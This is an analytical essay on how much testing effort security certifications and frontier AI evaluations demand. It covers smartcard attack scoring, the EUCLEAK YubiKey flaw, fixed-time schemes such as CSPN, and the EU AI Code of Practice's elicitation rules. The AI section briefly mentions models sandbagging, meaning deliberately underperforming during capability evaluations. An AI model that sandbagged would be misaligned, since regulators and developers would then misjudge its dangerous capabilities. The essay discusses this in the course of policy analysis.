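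Chip and card manufacturers, laboratories and certification bodies work together on the smartcard tables and the catalogue. They know the techniques and the price of equipment, but some of them also sell the products that evaluators will pass or fail using the tables. Revisions can change the verdict on an unchanged product. After a date set by the certification body, evaluators stop awarding points for the time and skill it took to invent a technique, so later attacks that use it score lower.

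BSI issued the Infineon certificate under EUCC, the EU's scheme based on Common Criteria. The European Commission set the scheme's rules in a January 2024 regulation. A group of national authorities endorses changes to the smartcard tables, but they are not binding until the Commission adds them to the regulation. The group endorsed the 2025 version in March 2025, but the Commission had not yet adopted it when ENISA published it.

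### About 80 evaluations and one missed flaw

In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to copy a YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are when they log in. The flaw was in Infineon's cryptographic library, which ran on the device's chip. When the chip signs a login request, it uses a secret random number, and the time one step of the calculation takes depends on that number. An attacker can open the device, hold a probe above the chip and read the timing from its electromagnetic signals. A few minutes of recording are enough to work out the private key for one account, although the attacker may also need the victim's password.

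Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the chips and the library went through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. The equipment for the attack cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche also used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, but was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough.

The project took two years, with long pauses, and Roche abandoned it in 2023 but later returned to it. A YubiKey doesn't let anyone choose or see its private keys, so Roche first practised on a smartcard from another manufacturer, Feitian. The card contained a similar Infineon chip, was cheap, and let him choose the keys. ENISA calls a card like this a "sibling product". If the card is on public sale but nobody knows that it can help with the attack, evaluators treat it as a restricted sample, which scores 2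 points.

The chips would probably have failed evaluation at AVA_VAN.5 if a laboratory had found the attack. A rough calculation with the smartcard tables follows.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month: 5 | Less than a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Number of devices | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
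| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Practice card | Restricted: 2 | Does not apply |
| Total | 15 | 10 |

The sum is 25, enough for AVA_VAN.4 but well short of the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. The table may understate how hard the attack is to repeat. The security company NCC Group tried it with a homemade probe and captured the signal in two weeks, but ran out of time before recovering a key (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*). If the attack is scored as taking more than four months to find and up to a month to repeat, with an expert needed for both, the total rises to 30. A certifier who scored it slightly higher, for instance by judging that it needed experts in several fields, could have passed the chips.

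The general table could give the opposite answer. If the research took more than six months of work in total, time alone scores 19 points. An expert, easy access and specialised equipment add 11, for a total of 30, which is above that table's pass mark of 25. A product with a flaw that is slow to find but quick to exploit can therefore pass under one table and fail under the other.

The scoring can't explain why the laboratories missed the flaw. They may have missed it partly because researchers thought this kind of calculation was safe. Roche cites a 2020 paper that described it as safe because nobody had published an attack of this type on it. A laboratory that searched the literature, as the higher levels require, would have found little reason to worry. But Roche was surprised that the chip took a varying amount of time to perform a very sensitive operation. The laboratories can also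 see the source code during an evaluation, whereas Roche had to reconstruct the calculation from the signals.

The number of evaluations makes the certificates look better supported than they were, because 80 evaluations with the same blind spot may provide little more evidence than one. If each evaluation had an independent 5 percent chance of finding the flaw, all 80 would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. Either the chance was much smaller or, more likely, the evaluations weren't independent. Laboratories work from the same catalogue and published research, and many of the certificates were renewals for chips that laboratories had already examined.

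Time may also have been a factor. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, after the laboratory has analysed where it might be vulnerable. Those months have to cover everything the chip does, while Roche could keep returning to one operation over two years.

Infineon developed a patch within months, but owners of existing YubiKeys can't update the software on them. Infineon offered Roche a patched chip to test, but he declined because he couldn't check the repair properly without the source code, and he left that to the laboratories. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI later issued new certificates for three Infineon computer security chips with updated software. *Yubikey cloning attack*, also from heise online, reports that BSI found German identity cards and passports were not vulnerable, because they don't combine Infineon's chips with its library.

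### The terminal that nobody had certified

Sixteen years earlier, *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) had described attacks on two widely used shop PIN terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. The card and the terminal exchanged the customer's account details and PIN without encryption, so anyone who could reach the connection could record them. A compartment in the Ingenico terminal gave attackers access to that connection. According to the paper, as quoted in ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*, an attack that should have cost $25,000 needed only a bent paperclip, a needle, a short piece of wire and some creative thinking.

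A terminal vulnerable to this attack would fail at any level of Common Criteria. Even if a proficient attacker took a month to develop it, the attack would score 4 for time, 3 for expertise and 1 for easy access, and the total of 8 points is in the lowest band. In a follow-up paper, *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009) blamed both the design of the terminals and the processes used to certify them.

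The case turned out to be a poor test of Common Criteria. The Ingenico terminal was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, but the researchers couldn't find out which laboratory had done it and were refused a copy of the report, though the laboratory's name and the report should both have been public. They later learned that a licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal without involving a government body that could issue a certificate, according to *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012). The case therefore shows that a company could use the Common Criteria name without completing the process, and that a shop or bank had no easy way to tell.

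### Who pays the laboratory

The sponsor normally chooses and pays the laboratory. Drimer and colleagues argued that the incentives in certification can lead to failures like those they had found. A laboratory that discovers a serious flaw delays the sponsor's product, and the sponsor can choose another laboratory next time. The laboratory therefore has a commercial reason to do no more than the certification body requires. The people who rely on the certificate, such as a bank's customers, have no say in which laboratory is chosen.

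The schemes rely on supervision to counter this. Laboratories need a licence, and a national body reviews their work before issuing a certificate. The smartcard guidance requires a laboratory to explain any departure from the suggested testing time. EUCC adds a national authority that supervises certificate holders and the bodies that issue certificates. In Germany, however, that authority is a division of BSI, which also issues the certificates.

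The terminal case gives this defence some support, because the missing step was the government's review, which *How Certification Systems Fail* calls critical. EUCLEAK shows the limits of supervision, since certification bodies reviewed all of those evaluations and still missed the flaw. A reviewer can check whether a laboratory followed the catalogue and justified its scores, but will struggle to notice an attack that nobody thought of.

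Neither case proves that a laboratory went easy on a paying customer. The laboratories that examined Infineon's chips may have worked conscientiously but shared a mistaken belief with most of their field. The incentive to go easy is still a concern, especially because the product's buyer bears much of the risk. In its certificate for the Infineon chips, BSI disclaims any endorsement or warranty.

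A regulator or a group of buyers could pay the laboratory instead, which would remove its reason to please the manufacturer. They would still have to decide how long the laboratory should search for attacks, because the points only rate the attacks it finds. Some certification schemes fix the laboratory's hours before it starts.

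## Fixing the tester's hours in advance

A certifier can also set the tester's effort in advance, then report what the tester found. Burglary ratings are the clearest example. Under UL 687, the American standard for burglary-resistant safes, testers attack a safe with listed tools for a set number of minutes. The safe passes if they can neither open the door nor cut a hole of a given size. Testers also make a timed attack by hand under EN 1627, the European standard for doors, windows and shutters. The table gives the main classes.

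| Class | Minutes of attack | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| UL 687: TL-15 | 15 | Hand tools, lock picks, portable electric tools, carbide drills, pressure devices |
| TL-30 | 30 | The same, plus abrasive cutting wheels and power saws |
| TRTL-30 | 30 | The TL-30 tools, plus a cutting torch |
| TRTL-60X6 | 60 | The TRTL-30 tools |
| TXTL-60X6 | 60 | The TRTL-30 tools, plus explosives |
| EN 1627: RC 2 | 3 | Screwdriver, pliers, wedges |
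| RC 3 | 5 | The same, plus a second screwdriver and a crowbar |
| RC 4 | 10 | The RC 3 tools, plus hammer, saw, chisels and a cordless drill |
| RC 5 | 15 | The RC 4 tools, plus stronger power tools, such as a small angle grinder |
| RC 6 | 20 | The RC 5 tools, plus a larger angle grinder |

"X6" means that testers may attack any of the safe's six sides. In the other UL classes they attack only the door and front. The minutes include only time spent working on the target, so the clock stops while a tester rests or changes a drill bit. A test of an RC 3 window can last 20 minutes but includes only five minutes of attack.

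These figures give a jeweller whose guards take 20 minutes to answer an alarm a good reason to choose a TL-30 safe over a TL-15. The tool list also shows that a TL-15 safe can pass without being tested against an abrasive cutting wheel, which a burglar can buy in a hardware shop.

Rating safes by the minutes they resist cutting works well because each burglar has to do the cutting again. A software flaw like the one Roche found in the YubiKey can be slow to find but quick to exploit, so a laboratory's hours have to represent a search that many attackers can share and continue for years.

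### Twenty-five days for an IT product

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, has run a fixed-time scheme called CSPN ("first-level security certification") since 2008, at first as an experiment. The rules are in ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023). A laboratory normally gets 25 person-days, which it must use within eight weeks. It gets 10 more if essential security functions rely on cryptography. ANSSI can ask for a different total, and the laboratory can propose one if it justifies the change, for instance because the product uses proprietary protocols or the evaluators have its source code. The total must be between 15 and 60 days.

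Germany's BSI launched a similar scheme, the BSZ ("accelerated security certification"), in 2021. According to ANSSI and BSI's *Strengthening Cybersecurity with Fixed Time Cybersecurity Certification of IT-Products* (2022), the laboratory and the certification body agree on the time budget before work starts, matching it to the expected attacker's strength and the product's complexity within the same range of 15 to 60 days. The main document the manufacturer must write is only about ten pages long. Since June 2022 each agency has in principle recognised the other's certificates, with some exceptions.

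The manufacturer pays the laboratory, as in Common Criteria, but has little contact with it during the test. ANSSI calls this "tunnel mode". The manufacturer can't update the product, can speak to the evaluators only if they ask, and sees no results until ANSSI has approved them. These restrictions keep the work on schedule and prevent the manufacturer from fixing each flaw as the laboratory finds it.

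Evaluators can't try everything in 25 days, so they must choose. Under ANSSI's *Critères pour l'évaluation en vue d'une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024), they plan tests that cover every exposed part of the product, justify their priorities, and check the easiest attacks first. They can change the plan if they find something promising. If a product has too many known vulnerabilities for the laboratory to analyse in time, the evaluators may fail it, so the manufacturer can't benefit from giving them too much to check.

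ANSSI also refuses to certify some functions, including intrusion detection and file filtering, because it has no established state of the art for judging them. It is hard to justify a fixed number of hours when nobody knows which attacks testers should try first.

### Some disqualifying attacks take longer than the test

CSPN evaluators work to fixed hours, but they also score any attack they find, using a table almost identical to the general Common Criteria one. A product fails if any attack scores 13 or less, which is the same threshold as for AVA_VAN.3.

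The two tables score specialised software differently, which can change the result. It scores 2 points in ANSSI's table but 4 in the general one, where it can count as specialised equipment. An attack that takes an expert a week, with restricted documents, specialised software and unlimited access to the product, scores 14 under Common Criteria, enough for AVA_VAN.3, but 12 under CSPN, where the product fails.

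A product can pass because the evaluators ran out of time to find an attack that would have disqualified it. An expert who needs two months to develop an attack, using public information and an ordinary computer, scores 7 for time and 6 for expertise. The total is 13, so the product should fail. A proficient attacker who needs three months also scores 13. But three months of full-time work is about 65 days, more than even the largest CSPN budget, and the laboratory has to check everything else within that budget.

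Evaluators can make up some of the difference. They may be more skilled than the attacker they stand in for, and they sometimes have the source code or a version of the product opened up for testing. How much time this saves depends on the product.

According to ANSSI, a pass means the laboratory confirmed that the product provides the security functions its maker described, and found no vulnerability it could exploit at the Enhanced-Basic level during the evaluation. ANSSI adds that nobody can guarantee the product has no exploitable vulnerability.

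### What "high" means, and what a certificate leaves out

The European standard EN 17640 gives national fixed-time schemes a common method. In the edition from the Slovenian standards body, SIST (2023), each scheme sets the number of days, but must first assess the risks in its field and decide which attackers to consider. The standard covers the three assurance levels in EU cybersecurity law (basic, substantial and high). It requires penetration testing, in which evaluators try to break in, only at the high level. At the basic level, a manufacturer can assess its own product.

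According to ANSSI, CSPN meets the standard's requirements for the high level. A buyer could easily misunderstand this, because a CSPN product only has to withstand Enhanced-Basic attackers, two steps below those that Common Criteria calls High. A note in the standard explains that a fixed-time scheme is unlikely to handle Moderate or High attackers, because evaluators would probably need detailed documentation to match them. The standard also warns that it uses these terms differently from the law.

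A certificate also depends on the conditions the manufacturer set. BSI (2025) certified the LANCOM 1930EF, a device that connects company offices over the internet, for two years from January 2025. LANCOM Systems' *LANCOM BSZ Security Target 1930EF* assumes that only trustworthy staff can physically reach the device, and that its administrator is honest and competent and works on a secure computer. The evaluation excluded the serial port, the USB port and services using IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, because the company did not consider them part of typical use.

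Leaving out the two ports makes some sense if outsiders can't touch the device. Leaving out IPv6 matters more because its traffic arrives over the network. A customer who uses IPv6 can't rely on the certificate to cover it. ANSSI requires CSPN evaluators to consider active functions outside the certified list as possible ways into the product, even though they don't check that those functions work correctly.

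### Twelve weeks inside a bank

EU rules set a minimum effort for testing banks but no maximum. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. The testers attack the firm's live systems, imitating groups that might really target it, and most of the firm's staff don't know about the test.

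The European Commission set the details in Delegated Regulation 2025/1190. The active phase, when the testers carry out their attacks, must last at least 12 weeks. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming (simulated attacks on an organisation), and at least two other testers with two years each. The bank proposes which important functions to include, and its management body approves the scope. The authority must then validate the scope, which makes it harder for the bank to leave out a system it expects to do badly.

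Three people working full time for 12 weeks would put in 180 person-days, three times the CSPN maximum. But the rule fixes only the length of the phase, so a team that worked intermittently could meet it with much less work. Some waiting is reasonable, because real intruders often move slowly to avoid detection.

If the testers get stuck, a small group at the bank that knows about the test can give them a "leg-up", such as information or access, so that they can try the later steps of an attack. Otherwise they might spend all 12 weeks on the first barrier and learn nothing about the systems behind it. A test with a leg-up doesn't show that an outsider could have completed the whole attack unaided, so the bank needs to know where the testers had help.

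The test has no pass mark. The bank reports the main findings and its plans to fix them, and the authority attests that the test followed the rules. Another supervisor can take the attestation as confirmation that the bank made the required effort, but not that the bank is secure.

### Hours for the search, points for the attack

With fixed hours, a manufacturer knows roughly what an evaluation will cost and when it will end. A laboratory also can't win customers by offering a shorter search, which addresses part of Drimer and colleagues' concern about who pays. The laboratory could still assign less capable people. To limit this, ANSSI licenses laboratories for particular technical fields and can demand more work if it finds the testing insufficient, so the budget isn't completely fixed.

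Results are easier to compare if every product gets the same effort, but within CSPN and BSZ one product can get four times as many days as another. A product may get more days because it is more complicated, so someone comparing two certificates needs to know both the number of days and how much the laboratory had to examine.

The main weakness is that attackers don't have to stop when the laboratory does. Suppose a product has a flaw that a skilled person has a 1 percent chance of finding on each day of work. A laboratory with 25 days will miss it 78 percent of the time. Attackers who spend a combined 300 days will find it about 95 percent of the time. If a new tool raises the daily chance to 4 percent, they need only 75 days for the same chance of success. The laboratory's clean result then gives less assurance than it did on the day of the test, even though the product hasn't changed.

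An expiry date helps with this. CSPN certificates last three years and cover one version of the product. ANSSI can suspend a certificate earlier if someone discovers a vulnerability. The company then has a month to propose a remedy and up to three more to carry it out. Burglary ratings also become outdated as portable tools become more powerful, although a burglar with a better grinder still has to cut each safe separately.

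A points score holds up better when attackers simply have more time, because it describes how hard a known attack is. Using it to show that a laboratory searched hard enough can be misleading. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025), in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, describe how a Polish laboratory tried to show that its tests of a digital signature product were demanding enough for AVA_VAN.5. They knew of no commonly recognised source of attack methods for software, so they scored their own tests with the CSPN table. One test came to 29 points:

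- 7 for more than a month of work
- 8 for experts in several fields
- 11 for critical knowledge, because the team had reviewed the source code
- 1 for easy access
- 2 for specialised software

Without the 11 points for the source code, the score would be 18. A team could also raise the score by working more slowly. Because 29 is above the AVA_VAN.5 pass mark of 25, the product could have passed even if this test had broken it. The score shows that the laboratory tried a difficult attack, but not that it had ruled out lower-scoring attacks, which would have failed the product if they had worked.

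CSPN uses hours to limit the search and points to judge what evaluators find, which is better than using either alone. But if 13 points can represent three months of work, a scheme meant to rule out such attacks has to give evaluators enough time, or enough extra access, to find them. The EU's Code of Practice for AI models also contains a fixed-time figure, 20 business days, but it has no points system for judging what evaluators find.

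## Who sets the effort for frontier AI models

Developers of frontier AI models still mostly decide for themselves how hard to test them. The EU has gone furthest towards an outside standard. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice to help companies that make general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with "systemic risk", which are the most advanced models on the EU market. The drafters assumed that these rules would affect only about 5 to 15 companies.

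A company that signs must consider four risks in particular: attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of the model. It must carry out a full assessment at least once before putting the model on the market. Appendix 3 sets the testing effort for that assessment. At other points in the model's life, the company can run lighter checks that don't have to meet the same standard.

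### Matching the misuse actor

Under Appendix 3.2, developers must use elicitation that is at least "state of the art", defined as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. A developer therefore can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors' tests are equally weak. The listed methods include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, better scaffolds and tools, and more inference compute. The developer must also try to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging.

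The appendix also sets two minimums. The developer must be at least as able to elicit the model's capabilities as the people or groups who would use it to cause harm in the scenario being tested. Its testing must also match the model's expected use. For example, a company that plans to sell its model as a coding agent has to test it with equivalent tools, even if its only current product is a chat window. If the developer knows how customers use similar models and can't rule out the same use of this one, its testing must match that use too.

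The first minimum has the same gap as the UK's motivated intruder test. The drafters gave figures for a thief who tries to steal a model's weights, but none for a misuse actor. The developer also writes the risk scenarios, so it largely chooses the attacker it has to match. If it chooses a lone amateur with a chat window, it can meet the minimum with fairly little effort. The state-of-the-art requirement should prevent the worst cases, but only if somebody outside the company can say what the state of the art is.

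### Twenty business days

Appendix 3.4 covers the evaluators and their elicitation budget. The team needs technical expertise and knowledge of the relevant field. A member can show this with a PhD, recognised publications, a widely used evaluation method they developed, three years of relevant work, or equivalent experience. These qualifications are only examples.

The developer must give the team suitable access to the model, including to a helpful-only version if one exists. It must also pay for enough computing power to run long tests, run them in parallel and repeat them. The engineering budget must cover checking the results for software bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. These requirements are sensible, but they specify the amount of each only as "adequate".

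The exception is time, where the drafters say that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Those days have to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results, so the time left for attacking the model may be much shorter.

The Code's figure is also hard to compare with the budgets in France's CSPN scheme, because it is in elapsed days and CSPN budgets are in person-days. A lone evaluator would put in 20 person-days, less than the usual CSPN budget of 25. A team of three would put in 60, the CSPN maximum. A developer could satisfy it either way, provided its staffing was adequate.

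Twenty days is not a strict minimum either. The drafters offer it as an example of appropriate time, and the right amount depends on the risk and on how new the method is. A developer that reruns an established test in a week could argue that it had no design work to do. The more serious problem is probably that 20 days may be too few. If the relevant misuse actor would spend six months on an attack, evaluators may not match them in 20 days without more people or better access. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to match the actor, so a developer can't treat 20 days as enough in every case.

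### When a developer can do without outsiders

With two exceptions, Appendix 3.5 also requires developers to have independent evaluators test the model under the same appendix. The suggested 20 days therefore applies to outsiders as well as to the developer's own staff.

A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of both general ability and the dangerous ability in question, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, and leave a wide enough safety margin for errors in the comparison.

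This exception saves a lot of duplicated work on smaller models, but it depends heavily on the reference model. A model marketed before the Code was published can serve as a reference without going through the Code's full assessment, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If the earlier developer did not try hard enough to draw out that model's capabilities, such grounds may have gone unnoticed. When a reference model loses its status, developers that relied on it have six months to find another or complete the work they skipped.

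The other exception is for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. To qualify, a developer must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. The drafters evidently worried that a developer might search in good faith and find nobody, which is reasonable because few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help with biological weapons. But the exception also gives developers less reason to pay for training new evaluators than a strict requirement would.

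Developers can object to the whole appendix because the AI Act's recitals mention "internal or independent external testing", whereas the Code makes external testing the default. A company with a large and competent test team may see this as an obligation that legislators never imposed. But the Code is only one way to comply with the Act, and a company that dislikes its terms can try to show compliance in another way.

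### A voluntary code with fines behind it

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Nvidia are not on the list, but whether the Act applies to a company does not depend on signing.

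The Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them at first. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement begins in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for those already on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

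The Commission's power to evaluate models may affect developers' effort more than the fines do. A developer that stops testing after a week now risks having the Commission's experts spend two months on the same model and find what it missed. But if the experts also find nothing, the Commission would have to base any argument that the developer's test was inadequate on the words "state of the art" and "adequate" and one example of 20 days.

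The Code may also influence developers outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as a minimum standard that might show which norms are shaping expectations worldwide. Such influence seems plausible for companies that sell one model globally, because they have little reason to run weaker tests for other markets.

### The 1 percent rule and what replaced it

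Anthropic once had a numerical limit on this effort. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, a model reached the third safety level if it could do certain dangerous things either immediately or after improvements that cost less than 1 percent of its total training cost. Such improvements might include fine-tuning or a better scaffold.

An outsider who knew the training cost could calculate the limit. For a model that cost $100 million to train, Anthropic had to consider improvements costing up to $1 million. For a $1 billion model, the limit was $10 million, where Zhang's richest tier of attackers begins.

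But an attacker's budget doesn't depend on what the developer spent. If a model cost only $10 million to train, the rule covered improvements costing up to $100,000, and a group with $1 million could spend ten times that. The percentage also didn't account for skill, so a scaffold that cost $500 to run counted as cheap even if only a handful of engineers could have built it. And no evaluator can try every improvement below the limit, so someone still had to decide when to stop looking.

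In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the percentage with a description of the attacker. To show that a model lacked a dangerous ability, the company had to show that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources to draw conclusions about realistic attackers. The researchers had to assume that someone might steal the weights or get past the safeguards, and they had to test a version of the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities. They also had to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

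Anthropic replaced a number, 1 percent of a known sum, with a description of a realistic attacker. This describes the danger better but makes Anthropic's promise harder to check, because two honest reviewers could disagree about what such an attacker can afford far more easily than about 1 percent of a known sum. The smartcard industry did the opposite and turned descriptions of attackers into numbers.

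Other developers also rely on descriptions. OpenAI says in its April 2025 framework that its evaluations should approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. Its testers are to use a version that almost never refuses and the best scaffolds available at the time. Google DeepMind says in its 2025 framework that it seeks to equip models with suitable scaffolding, so that it also tests the kind of system people are likely to build with them. This aim is closer to the Code's rule on expected use than to its rule on misuse actors, because ordinary customers and determined attackers may build very different things.

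### Scoring the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company justifies its elicitation methods as thorough enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. For full marks, a company has to explain why its tests would find the most that such attackers could achieve with their resources, and give details such as how much computing power it uses for fine-tuning.

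The table gives the scores on that criterion and two related ones. "Later improvements" means explaining how the company accounts for better fine-tuning, scaffolds and other methods, including those that appear after the test. "Outside checks" means having independent parties run or repeat the tests.

| | Elicitation matches attackers | Later improvements | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% | 25% |
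| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Companies did better on elicitation than on most of the other criteria. Their median score for elicitation was 37.5 percent, about twice the median of 18 percent for the policies as a whole. OpenAI scored highest because it described several elicitation strategies in some detail. Anthropic and Microsoft recognised that they had to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no quantities.

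A company can commit to frequent testing without committing to thorough testing. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 percent on evaluation frequency because it commits to evaluating its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, but it scored zero on elicitation. OpenAI scored 90 percent on elicitation and zero on frequency. Testing every three months does not correct for under-elicitation, and a single excellent test can go out of date when someone publishes a better scaffold.

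The scores have limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored only the written policies, so a company that tests thoroughly but writes little would do badly. They checked whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is good. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its policy. They also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, so the 75 percent is for a promise that Anthropic has since rewritten.

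There is also evidence that companies don't always keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests. xAI's draft policy set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final policy, released a month after the model, no longer included the specific thresholds.

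### American laws and an accord

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, and they can be liable for up to $1 million per violation. Developers must describe their approach to outside assessment, but the law does not specify how much testing is enough. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

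Companies may have an incentive to avoid precise promises. A company that commits to 40 days of testing by a team of six breaks its word if it stops after 30 days, while one that promises "appropriate" elicitation can defend almost any amount of effort. Neither promise has to meet a set minimum, so a cautious lawyer would probably recommend the vague one. Concern for reputation may still encourage companies to be precise, because outsiders such as SaferAI publish scores that reward detail.

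New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it also leaves the amount of elicitation to them. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on misuse, AI 800-1. Its second draft, from January 2025, advises developers to profile who might misuse a model and how, but it doesn't specify how many days or how much money developers should spend to match those people's efforts.

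The White House has also preferred voluntary measures. An order in June 2026 invited companies to give national security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the government cannot use the review to approve or block a release. Like the Code's 20 days, the 30-day window is a poor guide to effort, because an agency could assign 20 specialists to a model for the whole month or two for an afternoon.

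In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a broader accord with President Trump. The signatories include two large companies that haven't signed the EU's Code. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering whether to give it legal force.

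The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

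None of these commitments sets a level of testing effort. The January standards could, but they are internal and may differ across the six companies. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. A little oddly, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor might check.

An auditor could attack the model with its own scaffolds and budget, or could read the company's procedures and confirm that staff followed them. The second kind of audit is much cheaper, but it wouldn't detect under-elicitation if the procedures were too weak. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored took this second approach, limiting its roughly annual outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

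Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. The question is still a good one, because a company that signed the accord could hire a firm that has never tested a frontier model, whereas CSPN laboratories need a licence.

### The arguments over who should decide

The developer knows the model best. It built the model, has every version of it, and knows which products it plans to make from it. An outsider would need to know those plans to test the expected use. The developer can also react fastest. If someone publishes a better scaffold, its staff can try it the next day without a new contract or a public consultation. And since the developer decides whether to release the model, it is the obvious party to hold responsible if the test was too weak.

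But this is mostly an argument for letting the developer run the tests, not for letting it decide how much testing is enough. Every extra week of testing can delay a product, and competitors may not wait. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI both had policy clauses allowing them to judge their protections partly against what rivals did. Under Anthropic's policy, the company might lower its own requirements if another company developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that it would then be adding little to the overall risk. Each company can make that argument about the others, so standards can fall without anyone deciding that they should.

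An outside evaluator doesn't profit from the release, and one that works with several developers can notice when a company's methods have fallen behind. These are good reasons to trust its judgement about how hard to try more than the developer's, at least when it is really independent.

The developer usually controls the contract, so the incentive problem that Drimer and colleagues described in security certification applies here too. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The Code helps by requiring adequate time and resources for outside evaluators too. But it lets a developer rely on the evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff, and an evaluator that wants the contract is unlikely to say it doesn't.

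Evaluators are also less accountable than they appear. If an evaluator finds nothing and the model later helps someone attack a hospital, the evaluator may lose its reputation, but it didn't decide to release the model, and it can fairly say that it did what its contract allowed.

A regulator can bind every developer and has no product to sell, and courts and legislators can review its decisions. The Commission may also learn things that no single company knows, because developers send it reports on their models under the Code. If five companies test for the same risk and one spends a tenth as much as the others, the Commission is well placed to notice.

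It may not have enough staff to do so. In a statement published with the Code, the experts who led the drafting praised the staff of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but said there were too few of them. They wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200. They also warned that staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. A regulator in that position would struggle to define state-of-the-art elicitation, let alone check whether a developer had done it.

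Money and better recruitment can change this. The drafters pointed to the UK's AISI, which had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying more than government usually does and hiring faster. This shows that a government can acquire the knowledge, but because AISI has no regulations to enforce, it doesn't show that a regulator can use that knowledge quickly against a reluctant company.

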